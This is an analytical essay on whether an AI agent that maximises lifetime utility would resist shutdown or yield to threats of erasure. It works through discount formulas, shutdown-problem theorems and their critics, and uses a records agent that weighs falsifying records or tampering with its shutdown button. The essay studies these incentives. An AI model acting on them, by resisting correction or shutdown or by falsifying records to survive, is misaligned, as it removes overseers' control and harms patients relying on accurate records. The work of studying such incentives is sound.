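# Self-preservation and threats of destruction: would an agent that maximises lifetime utility give in?

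## What lifetime utility, self-preservation and threats are

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. A common model gives the agent a number, its utility, for each period in which it exists, and assumes that it acts to maximise the total. Such an agent gets no utility after it stops existing. Anyone able to destroy it can therefore take away all the utility it still stands to gain, and can try to make it obey by threatening to do so.

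Suppose an agent looks after a hospital's records and gets its utility from keeping them accurate. Someone who controls the server orders it to falsify one set of records and threatens to erase it at once if it refuses. The agent gets a utility of 1 in every period, starting now, and gives each period 0.99 of the weight of the one before, so its whole future is worth 100. Falsifying the records would lose it 5 now, leaving 95, while erasure would leave it with 0. Obeying looks better on these numbers, but an agent that reasons this way gives everyone with access to the server a way to control it through threats.

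### Utility over a lifetime

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Few actions have certain results, so the agent uses expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. If being left undisturbed has a utility of 100 and immediate destruction has a utility of 0, an action with a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

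John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility whenever its preferences among gambles meet four conditions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) sets out these conditions for AI systems. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences are not circular. If it ranks one gamble between two others, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one. Mixing two gambles with the same third one does not reverse their order. The theorem leaves open what the agent cares about, including whether it cares about anything that happens after it ceases to exist.

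To get from single outcomes to a stretch of time, Hibbard uses the example of a company. A dollar of profit next year is worth less than a dollar today, say γ dollars, where γ lies between 0 and 1. A dollar in two years is then worth γ², and the company tries to maximise the whole discounted stream. Put utility in the place of profit, stop the sum when the agent stops, and the result is lifetime utility:

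U = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + … + γᵀu_T

Here uₜ is the utility the agent receives t periods from now, γ is the discount factor, and T is the last period in which the agent exists, if there is one. The agent usually does not know T, so it maximises the expected value of the sum. Its continuation value, V, is its expected lifetime utility from now on if it continues to exist.

Stopping the sum at T adds to the standard theory. Hibbard notes that in his own framework the agent keeps acting into the future with no possibility of dying. An incentive to survive therefore depends on the value the theorist gives to not existing, as well as on discounting. Choosing zero for that value can affect what the agent prefers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper on AI systems that accept correction by their makers, points out that adding a constant to every utility normally leaves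 an agent's preferences unchanged. But in a sum that ends with the agent, adding a constant to each period can change them. An agent whose every remaining period is worth −1 would rather stop existing. If we add 2 to each period of existence, and nothing to the periods after it, the same agent would rather continue.

World-directed utility, by contrast, depends on how the world goes, including after the agent has ceased to exist. Suppose there are two machines that make paperclips. The first counts only the paperclips it makes while it is running, and the second counts all the paperclips that anyone ever makes. Each makes one paperclip per period and discounts future paperclips by a factor of 0.99 per period, so its own output is worth 100 in total. If the owner scrapped either machine, a newer one working at nine-tenths of the speed would replace it. The first machine would lose all 100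 units of utility, because it doesn't count the replacement's paperclips. The second would lose only 10, and if the replacement were faster, it would prefer to be scrapped. So to tell whether a threat of destruction would move an agent that values paperclips, we need to know whose paperclips it counts, and over what period.

### Survival as an end and as a means

An agent can value survival for its own sake, which makes self-preservation a final goal, or as a means to other things it values, which makes self-preservation instrumental. Humans seem to do both. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine offering the agent a thousand extra periods of existence in a sealed box, where it can get nothing else it cares about. It would give something up for them only if survival is among its final goals. A maximiser of lifetime utility values survival only as a means, unless bare existence is one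 of the things that give it utility. Its case is special because survival is a means to everything it values.

The best-known argument that survival is a means to most ends comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot built to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) explained that the robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own values. The robot will therefore act strongly to prevent it, even if nobody has programmed it to fear death.

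The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the claim more exact in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is on his list because an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving. He disliked the word "drive", because something can be useful for most goals without anyone feeling an urge to do it, as with filing a tax return. He also saw that software that can copy itself exactly need not care much about any particular copy. That is plainly right for the second paperclip machine, since a duplicate with the same goal makes the same paperclips. For an agent that maximises lifetime utility, it is right only if the duplicate's utility counts as the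 agent's own.

Soares and colleagues argue that, for almost any utility function, an agent has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can reach higher values of that function by continuing to operate. Critics have questioned the step from survival being useful to an agent being likely to pursue it. The simplest objection, made in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that agents generally have several goals, and what serves one may damage the others. Even if survival helps with one goal, we can't tell what the agent will do without knowing its other goals and their weights. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the convergence thesis, supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. He found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping the desires they have. The second finding agrees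 with Bostrom, though an agent can preserve its desires without preserving itself, for instance by passing them to a successor.

The objection from several goals is much weaker against the lifetime maximiser. Whatever goals such an agent has, each adds to its utility only while it exists, so its absence can't serve any of them. The objection then depends only on the sign of V, the sum of the agent's future utility. If going on means doing things it hates period after period, that sum may be negative, and then the agent has no reason to fear destruction.

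Survival can also turn from a means into an end by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which people want an AI system to shut down, but the system comes to value the steps towards shutting down in themselves. It then has a reason to stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. This reason has little to do with the argument about the chess robot, and a calculation of the system's lifetime utility based on the goals its makers intended would leave it out.

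### Threats, warnings and offers

A threat is a declaration that, unless the target meets a demand, the threatener will make it worse off than it would otherwise have been. The man with access to the server makes such a threat. If he had stayed away, the agent would have had its 100. Now it gets 95 if it yields and, if he means what he says, 0 if it refuses.

Three other kinds of declaration can sound like threats. In a warning, the harm does not depend on the speaker's wish to change the target's behaviour. For example, a technician might tell the agent that running a certain job will overheat the server and destroy the agent. She is giving it information, and would gain nothing by making the server overheat. An offer leaves the target no worse off than before if it declines. If someone promises the agent a benefit worth 10 for a task that lowers its utility by 5, it ends with 105 if it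 agrees and 100 if it declines. Hard bargaining is an offer in which the speaker keeps most of the gain. The same person could give 10, but says "6, take it or leave it". The agent may resent getting 101 when it might have had 105, but it still has 100 if it declines.

"Worse off" here means worse off than the baseline of 100, and people often disagree about what the baseline should be. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond, and a stranger who could easily pull him out tells the child's father that he will do it for $1,000. If the baseline is what would happen with the stranger absent, the child drowns, so the stranger is offering a rescue at a price. But he is threatening to let the child die if the baseline is what he ought to do, which is to save him. The father has the same two options under either description, a rescued child and $1,000 less, or a dead child, so the payoffs don't determine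 whether the stranger is making an offer or a threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, includes a possible definition of the default: what the other party would have done if they were just maximising their own utility. By this definition, a selfish stranger who would have walked on is making an offer, while a kind one who would have jumped in for nothing, had he not noticed that the father had money, is making a threat. The definition doesn't need a theory of what people owe each other, but its results can be odd. The essay gives the example of a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency, which would count as extortion of egoists even though it makes nearly everybody better off. Someone could also abuse the definition by acquiring a taste for destroying things. He could then truthfully say that he would have destroyed them anyway and is only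 offering to hold back.

Threats to turn a machine off have the same ambiguity. Suppose an operator tells an agent that she will shut it down unless it does some unpleasant work. If the agent earns less than its electricity costs and she would have shut it down this week anyway, she is offering it more life in exchange for work. If she would have kept it running, she is threatening it. An agent that considers only the current choice can ignore the distinction, since it compares 95 with 0 in both cases. The distinction matters once the agent's answer affects what people will propose to it next. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains, giving in to extortion gives others a reason to extort, whereas accepting a bargain gives them a reason to offer more bargains.

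### The basic threat game

The threatener first decides whether to make the threat. The target then yields or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener either carries out the threat or relents. Suppose the falsified records are worth g to the threatener, and he loses k if he carries out the threat, through trouble or the loss of a useful machine. Once he has made the threat, the payoffs are as follows, with the target's first in each cell.

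| | Threatener punishes a refusal | Threatener relents |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields | 95, g | 95, g |
| Target refuses | 0, −k | 100, 0 |

The target of a threat does better to yield if the threatener will punish a refusal, and to refuse if he will relent. The threatener's choice is more puzzling, because he makes it only after the threat has failed. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example with money. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob gives her $1,000. If he refuses, she can keep her $10,000 or press the button and have $9,500, and pressing it won't get her the $1,000.

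Two pairs of choices are therefore stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Either the target yields to a threatener who is set to punish, or the target refuses and the threatener relents. If the threatener decides afresh after a refusal, and k is above zero, only the second pair remains. The first requires that he has bound himself beforehand, has a reputation to keep, or enjoys punishing. The target can seldom be sure which kind of threatener it faces, so it has to estimate the chance that he will carry out the threat. This estimate is the execution probability, q, and the target does better to yield when q is above a certain value, called the critical risk.

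The target has a third option that the table leaves out, which is to resist by acting to take away the threatener's power to carry out the threat. Thomas Hobbes discussed both yielding and resisting in 1651, when he wrote about people with no government over them. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he held that promises made out of fear are binding in that condition. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom for his life must pay it, because he has contracted to exchange money for his life. Hobbes's baseline is a war of everyone against everyone, in which each person has a right to everything. The captor was therefore free to kill the prisoner, so sparing him counts as a benefit that the captor sells, though most people would call it extortion.

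But Hobbes thought that nobody can give up the right to defend his own life. He argued that every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it, and that a man gains no good by letting others kill him. A man may promise "unless I do so, or so, kill me", but he cannot promise not to resist when they come to do it, since resisting only risks death and not resisting makes it certain. Hobbes saw evidence that everyone knows this in the practice of his day, when armed men led criminals to execution even though the criminals had consented to the law that condemned them. An agent with only its lifetime utility to lose is in much the same position. It may well honour a bargain to do what someone demands in return for its existence. Its promise to submit quietly to its own destruction is worth far less, because it will have nothing left to gain by keeping that promise when the time comes.

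## Why a sum over a lifetime makes survival valuable

If the agent that looks after the hospital's records were erased, it would lose 100 units of utility. This loss depends on how much utility the agent gets in each period, how heavily it discounts later periods, how likely it is to survive into them, and on setting the value of not existing at 0.

### The value of continuing

Suppose an agent gets utility u in every period, starting now, and nothing else about its situation changes. One period from now it will face the same future as it faces today. Its continuation value is therefore u now, plus the same continuation value one period later, discounted once:

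V = u + γV

Solving for V gives:

V = u / (1 − γ)

With u = 1, V is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent lose ten times as much utility if it is destroyed, because a more patient agent gives more weight to periods far ahead. At 0.9, the first 7 or so periods account for half of the agent's lifetime utility, compared with about 69 periods at 0.99 and about 693 at 0.999.

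This agent expects to go on forever if nobody threatens it, and few agents can expect that. The hospital might close, or buy a different system. Let p be the chance, at the end of each period, that something of this kind ends the agent's existence. It then reaches the next period only with probability 1 − p, so:

V = u + γ(1 − p)V

V = u / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the denominator is 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, so V is about 50. This is about half of what the agent would have to lose without this steady risk.

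| | No risk | 1% risk per period | 10% risk per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |

Discounting and risk enter the formula as a product, so either can keep V small. A very patient agent that faces a 10% risk in every period has about as much to lose as an impatient one that faces no risk. Whether the risk recurs also matters a great deal. The agent in the running example would give up nearly 50 to remove a 1% risk that recurs in every period, but only about 1 if the same risk arose just once, at the end of this period.

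### Where death sits on the scale

These sums give death a value of 0 and every period of life a positive value. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out how much depends on these values for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it. At each step it acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward.

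The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Suppose they add up to 0.97. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing 0.03 as the probability of death, meaning that no next percept arrives. AIXI can't act again without one, because its rule for choosing each action takes the latest percept as an input.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can enter but never leave, where it gets the same percept forever. That percept includes a reward, which determines how bad dying is. Martin and colleagues proved that the two definitions lead to the same behaviour if this reward is 0. If an environment has missing probability, we can add a death percept that gets all of that probability, has a reward of 0, and repeats forever once it has come up. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards over all possible futures, weighted by their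 probabilities. Every step in the death state adds 0 to that sum, so the value doesn't change. AIXI therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, even though nobody assigned it that value.

Two theorems follow for AIμ, a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. Suppose one available action would certainly kill it at once and at least one other has a nonzero value. The fatal action is worth 0. If all rewards are zero or positive (for example, between 0 and 1), death has the lowest possible value, so the other action must be worth more and AIμ avoids the fatal one. If all rewards are negative (for example, between −1 and 0), every way of staying alive is worth less than death, so AIμ kills itself.

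The theorem on positive rewards covers only certain death, and an agent can avoid certain death while still taking many risks. Suppose the records agent could get 3 instead of 1 this period by taking an action with a 1% chance of erasure at the end of the period. The risky action is worth 3 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 100 = 101.01, slightly more than the 100 the agent gets from the safe one.

Soares and colleagues noticed that adding a constant to each period can turn an agent that wants to die into one that wants to live. It can also change which job an agent prefers. Suppose the records agent has to choose between a steady job, worth 1 per period forever, and an intensive one, worth 2 per period, that destroys the server after 50 periods. The steady job is worth 100 and the intensive job about 79. Now subtract 0.9 from every period of existence. The steady job loses 90 and falls to 10, while the intensive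 job loses only about 36, because it lasts only 50 periods, and falls to about 43. The agent now prefers the intensive job. If the server survived the intensive job and stood idle afterwards, both options would lose 90 and the steady job would still be ahead by 21. The constant therefore doesn't affect the choice in ordinary problems, where the agent exists for equally long whatever it chooses.

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number would not have changed the agent's preferences, because 0 stays at 0. Adding the constant would not have changed them either if it had also been added for the periods after death. For an agent that can die, the choice between a scale from 0 to 1 and a scale from −1 to 0 determines whether it wants to die, though a programmer might think of that choice as a matter of taste. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using this as a safety device, by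 giving an AI system negative rewards so that it would destroy itself once it was able to. They admitted that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

They also found that an agent which has to learn about its environment tends to underestimate its own risk of death, because it can only ever observe that it has survived. Suppose the records agent starts out thinking it equally likely that it is perfectly safe and that it faces a 1% risk in every period, and that the risk is real. If it survives 100 periods, it will give the risky hypothesis a probability of about 27%, and after 500 periods less than 1%. Its estimate of V will have risen from about 75 to nearly 100, though its situation is no safer. AIXI also comes to underestimate its risk, and in the limit it becomes certain that it will not die if it keeps acting as it has. It needn't conclude that it is immortal. If it has always stayed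 away from a cliff, it has not learned what happens to those who jump, and it may still believe that the fall would kill it.

### An agent with nothing to do but survive

For most agents, survival competes with other ways of increasing the sum, but *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent for which survival has no such competition. The agent can alter its own inputs with a "delusion box", and its program is stored in the environment, where other things can overwrite it. One of its inputs is a reward between 0 and 1, so it can easily get the maximum reward by setting the box to output a reward of 1 forever.

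After that, nothing it achieves in the outside world can raise its reward, and only a change to its program can lower it. Ring and Orseau compared it with a "survival agent", which gets 1 in each period when its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. In the simple case they considered, the only program that could replace the original is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report 0, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is running. The two agents then have the same utility function, so they behave the same way if they know their environment.

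Ring and Orseau presented this as an argument rather than a formal theorem. It relies on the convenient condition that the agent can fake its reward while still getting true information about everything else, because otherwise it couldn't see threats coming. They thought an agent that wants to observe a particular goal coming true would have this problem, because it has to replace what it sees to fake success. Such an agent might look for a safe place first, and they mention hiding, removing threats and negotiating as ways to get one.

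The agent in the running example is in much the same position as the one with the delusion box. It gets 1 unit of utility per period whatever it does, so it can increase its total only by surviving for more periods. Agents whose utility depends on doing something difficult will sometimes risk their survival to do it, as the records agent did when it accepted a 1% risk of erasure for 2 extra units.

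### What ends a lifetime

When a person dies, the death is permanent and there is seldom any doubt about who died. Both points are less clear for software, because an operator can pause a program and resume it later, delete it and restore it from a backup, run a second copy, or replace it with a newer version. The loss to a maximiser of lifetime utility in each case depends on which future periods count as its own.

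A pause is the mildest of these. In the framework of Martin and colleagues, time consists of cycles of action and percept, so a gap between two cycles takes no time for the agent, however long it lasts on the calendar. An agent that discounts by its own cycles therefore loses nothing from the pause itself. One that discounts by calendar time loses the utility of the periods it misses, which is about 9.6 out of 100 for a pause of ten periods. Either agent should worry that the operator may never restart it. A 5% chance of that lowers expected utility by 5, even for an agent that loses nothing from the pause itself.

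Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action, then restores the program on the next step. The agent loses only one step of utility each time, but as far as it knows, it loses nothing by avoiding the action. Once it thinks it sufficiently likely that it is in such an environment, it never tries the action again. If the action later becomes harmless, the agent will never find out.

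Whether deletion with a backup counts as death depends on what the agent regards as itself. The backup might hold the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Ring and Orseau's survival agent cares about whether its original code is there, so it treats restoration as a return to life. Another agent might count only the current run of the program, with everything it has learned since the run started. That agent would regard the restored program as a separate but identical agent, and deletion as the end of its own life.

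The table shows the loss to three agents that each produce 1 unit of utility per period and discount by calendar time at 0.99. Two of them maximise lifetime utility but count different periods as part of their lifetimes. The third has world-directed utility and counts the same output whoever produces it.

| Event | Lifetime utility, current run only | Lifetime utility, any run of the same code | World-directed utility |
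|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of ten periods | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Deletion, then restoration from a backup after ten periods | 100 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Immediate replacement by an exact copy | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate replacement by a successor with the same goal, working at nine-tenths of the speed | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Deletion with nothing in its place | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that cares about any run of the same code may or may not lose utility when a copy is deleted, because two copies can run at once. If it adds up the utility of both, it has 200 to lose, and deleting one copy reduces its total by 100. If it only cares that at least one copy is running, it loses nothing when one of the two is deleted. To predict what either agent will do, we only need to know which future periods it adds up, not which agent is right about what it is.

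World-directed utility made the second paperclip machine easy to replace, but it can make an agent harder to replace if the replacement has a different goal. Suppose the hospital wants to replace a system that produces one accurate record per period with one that destroys one per period. If the old system maximises lifetime utility, it loses 100, the same as if the hospital installed nothing. If it cares about the records, its utility goes from 100 to −100, so it loses 200 and has twice as much reason to prevent the change.

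### Whether most agents would avoid shutdown

An agent that maximises lifetime utility and has good periods ahead of it has a reason to avoid destruction, because destruction would remove those periods from the sum. Several researchers have tried to prove the much more general claim that most agents would avoid shutdown whatever their goals.

The first of these results comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which models the world as a finite set of states, each with its own reward. The agent moves between states by choosing actions. The paper defines a state's power, roughly, as the value the agent could achieve from there, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 per period on average, while one that can pick the better of two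 states and stay there gets 2/3. Shutdown is a state with no way out, so it gives the agent little power.

Turner and colleagues defined what "most" goals favour by taking a set of rewards and considering every way of rearranging them among the states. Suppose an agent can go to any of three states, one of which is shutdown, and must then stay there. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With more states, the share of cases in which shutdown gets the highest reward is smaller. The theorem covers much more complicated environments, as long as what the agent can do if it stays on includes a copy of what it can do after shutdown. It applies to agents that act optimally and can see everything relevant about their surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable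 Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to many agents that are not optimal, as long as changing their target can change what they do.

In this model, the shutdown state gives its own reward forever, and that reward can be the highest of all, whereas in lifetime utility the periods after the end count as 0 by definition. If all of an agent's periods of existence have positive utility, no rearrangement of those utilities could make destruction attractive, so we don't need to count rearrangements. Having options favours survival even if the utilities can be negative. Suppose a patient agent can choose between three permanent situations, each as likely to be bad as good, while death is worth 0. It prefers death only if all three are bad, which has a probability of 1/8. If shutdown instead drew its reward from the same lottery as the other three, it would be the best option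 1/4 of the time.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring the argument closer to systems that people actually train. A trained system's goals are not entirely random, because training rules out those that would have made it behave badly during training, but many different goals can remain. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent was trained with the coin always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fitted the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

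Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent with a goal of this kind in a new situation, from which it can reach none of the states it saw in training. It can shut down, which gives it a reward once and then nothing, or it can do something else. Some of the other states are recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them and collect their rewards each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that the agent can enter at once and stay in forever is worth 100 times its reward for a single visit. Shutdown would be better only if its one-time reward were more than 100 times as large as that single-visit reward. If the two rewards were swapped, so that the agent got the large one repeatedly and the small one only once, it would prefer to stay on.

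Neither state came up in training, so the goal with the swapped rewards fits the training as well as the original does. For each of the n recurrent states where a swap works, every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on. This means at least n out of every n + 1 goals avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if there are nine such states. The proof requires that rewards are never negative and that the agent is patient enough for the repeated visits to add up to more than one visit. To turn this share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assumed that the agent learns a goal in training and that all goals that fit the training are equally likely. They listed these as simplifications they would like others to relax.

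A theorem in *The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), starts instead from the agent's preferences and does not show how common such preferences are. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These actions change only the probability that someone presses the button. Suppose that shutdown is worth 0 to the agent and staying on is worth 100. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 10% chance of shutdown, so this option is worth 90. If prevention lowers the chance to 2%, it is worth 98. If trying to get the button pressed raises the chance to 90%, it is worth 10. The agent will choose prevention. For an agent that expects −100 from staying on, the same three actions are worth −90, −98 and −10, so it will try to get someone to press the button.

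Thornley proved this for every agent that meets six conditions, whether or not it maximises anything. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer, and its preferences are transitive. It looks at least one step ahead. It prefers a better chance of what it prefers, and it doesn't mind shifts of probability between things it is indifferent about. Finally, it doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tried to tamper with the button. A maximiser of expected lifetime utility automatically meets the first five conditions, and it meets the sixth unless its utility depends directly on whether it has tried to tamper.

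Tampering with a button takes time and resources, but this does not always deter an agent. A further theorem of Thornley's shows that an agent with a complete ranking of its options and even minimal patience will, in some cases, give up some utility early on to control the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. The formula for V shows how quickly this amount grows with patience for a maximiser of lifetime utility. Lowering the chance of shutdown from 10% to 2% is worth 8% of V, which is 0.8 for a discount factor of 0.9, 8 for 0.99 and 80 for 0.999.

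### Which objections survive

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that none of these results tells us much about real AI systems. Many of his objections concern the step from a count of possible goals to a prediction. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at less. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this agent will maximise the values it has, and that the number of rearrangements of those values that would have made it stay on doesn't affect its behaviour. He also doesn't think the rearrangements show that the agent could easily have had other values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't believe he could easily have had the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do doesn't make him any more likely to harm her either.

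*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, another of Thorstad's papers from the same year, uses the example of a pet albino snake to make this objection to Krakovna and Kramar. Someone who has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if he has never seen one. If all goals that fit his past experience were equally likely, he would be as likely to steal it as to walk away. Thorstad argues that trained systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, so a system with experience of shutdown requests would probably honour an unfamiliar one. This seems right as a criticism of the 90% figure, which depends entirely on treating the goals as equally likely. It is less reassuring if training contains few shutdown requests, and Thorstad agrees that including more of them would make systems safer.

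All of this concerns how likely a system is to have one goal rather than another. It doesn't apply once we assume that an agent maximises lifetime utility and has positive utility ahead of it, because that assumption already specifies the agent's goal. The albino snake example may give us reason to doubt that training will produce such an agent, but the agent would still value its future just as much.

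Another of Thorstad's objections is a serious problem for the counting argument, but not for a maximiser of lifetime utility. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states which the agent can never leave and where it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most agents will want to go there, which would be an easy way to make them safe. But if a sensible agent would see Dreamland as little different from being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. For a maximiser of lifetime utility, a thousand states worth 0 each are still worth 0 in total, so it stays out of Dreamland for the same reason as it avoids erasure. If counting sheep gave it more than 1 per period, it would go there.

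Thorstad's criticism of Thornley carries over, at least in part. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when he tells it to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once he has asked, it prefers dropping it to keeping it. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that has received no request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that a request to shut down could change the agent's choice in two ways. It could be evidence that staying on will have terrible results, and the agent might also care about doing what people ask.

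A maximiser of lifetime utility can learn from a request. Suppose the records agent expects 100 from staying on. The operator's request convinces it that there is a 30% chance of a disaster that would make its future worth −300. Staying on is now worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) = −20, so the agent will let her switch it off. But this works only if the disaster would reduce the agent's own utility while it still exists. If the agent gets utility only from accurate records, and its mistakes are going to kill patients while its records stay accurate, her warning gives it no reason to stop.

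The agent could also get utility from respecting people's wishes. If it dislikes disobedience, defying the operator might lower its utility by 10, say. That would stop it from tampering in the earlier example, where tampering raised its expected utility only from 90 to 98. But when the operator has just asked it to shut down, she is much more likely to press the button. If the chance is now 95%, leaving the button alone gives an expected utility of only 5. Tampering still reduces the chance to 2% and gives 98 before subtracting the loss from disobedience, so that loss would have to exceed 93 to prevent tampering. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would have to exceed 930. If the agent feels the loss only once, the loss has to outweigh everything the agent would gain from tampering over the rest of its existence. A dislike of disobedience is far more effective at preventing tampering if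 disobedience also lowers the agent's utility in every later period.

So for this agent the objection depends on what else is in its utility function and how much weight it has. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reasonably asks people who predict resistance to say how little they think a system would care about human wishes, and why. The same question applies to lifetime utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that a result which relies on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals can give only limited support to the claim that some means is useful for a wide range of goals. Lifetime utility is a substantial assumption. It gives exact figures for V, but only for agents that add up utility in this way, and experiments would have to test whether language models do anything similar.

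Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues move too quickly from agents that avoid shutdown to agents that gather resources at everyone else's expense. This objection is as strong for the lifetime maximiser as for any other agent. An agent can want very much to go on existing without wanting to disempower anybody, and it may lose less by surviving some other way. The records agent can stay in existence by fighting whoever controls the server, or by falsifying one set of records at a loss of 5. A large V gives it a strong reason to do one or the other, but we can't tell which from V alone.

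## How much a threat of destruction can extract

Suppose the records agent has no way of fighting back, and the man with access to the server will make his demand only once. If the agent yields, it pays the cost of the demand, c, and keeps its future, so it gets V − c. If it refuses, he erases it with probability q and it gets 0. Otherwise it keeps everything, so refusing has an expected utility of (1 − q)V. Yielding is at least as good when:

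V − c ≥ (1 − q)V

which simplifies to:

c ≤ qV

So the agent yields if the demand would take no more utility from it than the threat would on average. Dividing both sides by V gives the critical risk, c/V. For a demand of 5 and a future worth 100, this is 5%. At an execution probability of 4%, refusing is worth 96 and yielding 95, so the agent refuses. At 6%, refusing is worth 94, so it yields.

### The critical risk

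| Discount factor | V | Critical risk for a demand of 5 | Largest demand a 10% threat can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5% | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 100 |

The longer the agent's horizon, the less believable the threat has to be. The impatient agent in the first row would want some proof that the man can get into the server. The patient one in the last row would falsify the records even if it were 99% sure he was bluffing.

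The idea of a critical risk comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who gave a series of public lectures on coercion in Boston in 1959. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Casselman illustrates it with a victim who suffers damage of 20 if he complies, 100 if he refuses and the blackmailer punishes him, and 0 if he refuses and is not punished. The critical risk is then 20/100, or 1/5.

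Ellsberg's opening example was a bank teller in New York. In December 1958 an elderly woman passed him a note in which she claimed that the glass in front of her contained acid, that she would throw it in his face, and that she had two men in the bank. He gave her $3,420. The teller didn't need to think the glass probably contained acid to comply. The money belonged to the bank, so he presumably had little to lose by handing it over compared with a ruined face, and his critical risk was low.

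Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the same idea to nuclear war. He asked how likely an American attack would have to seem to Soviet leaders before they preferred to attack first. If that threshold was low, even ambiguous signs of an American attack could make a Soviet one look rational, so he wanted the United States to arrange its forces in ways that raised the threshold. Similarly, an agent with a critical risk of 0.5% might obey an anonymous message just because the sender knows the name of the server.

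The critical risk is higher when the agent has less to lose from destruction. If the agent also faces a steady 1% risk of ending for other reasons, V falls to about 50 and the critical risk for the same demand rises to 10%. If the hospital would restore the agent from a backup after ten periods, and the agent counts the restored program as itself, it would lose only 9.6 and the critical risk would be about 52%.

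The rule also assumes that an agent which yields is safe. But the man might erase it afterwards to cover his tracks, or the hospital might find the false records and do so. Let r be the probability of destruction after yielding. Yielding is then worth (1 − r)V − c, and the agent yields only when:

c ≤ (q − r)V

If refusing carries a 10% chance of erasure and yielding a 7% chance, the threat can extract at most 3% of the utility the agent would lose by being erased. A threatener therefore has to persuade the agent both that refusing is dangerous and that yielding is safer.

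### One favour or a lifetime of service

The man might want more than one set of false records. Suppose he demands a share s of the agent's utility in every period from now on. Yielding is worth (1 − s)V and refusing is still worth (1 − q)V, so the agent yields when:

s ≤ q

V cancels out because a longer future increases what the agent would lose from destruction and from servitude in the same proportion. A threat with a 10% chance of destruction can therefore extract a tenth of all future utility from an agent, whether its discount factor is 0.9 or 0.999.

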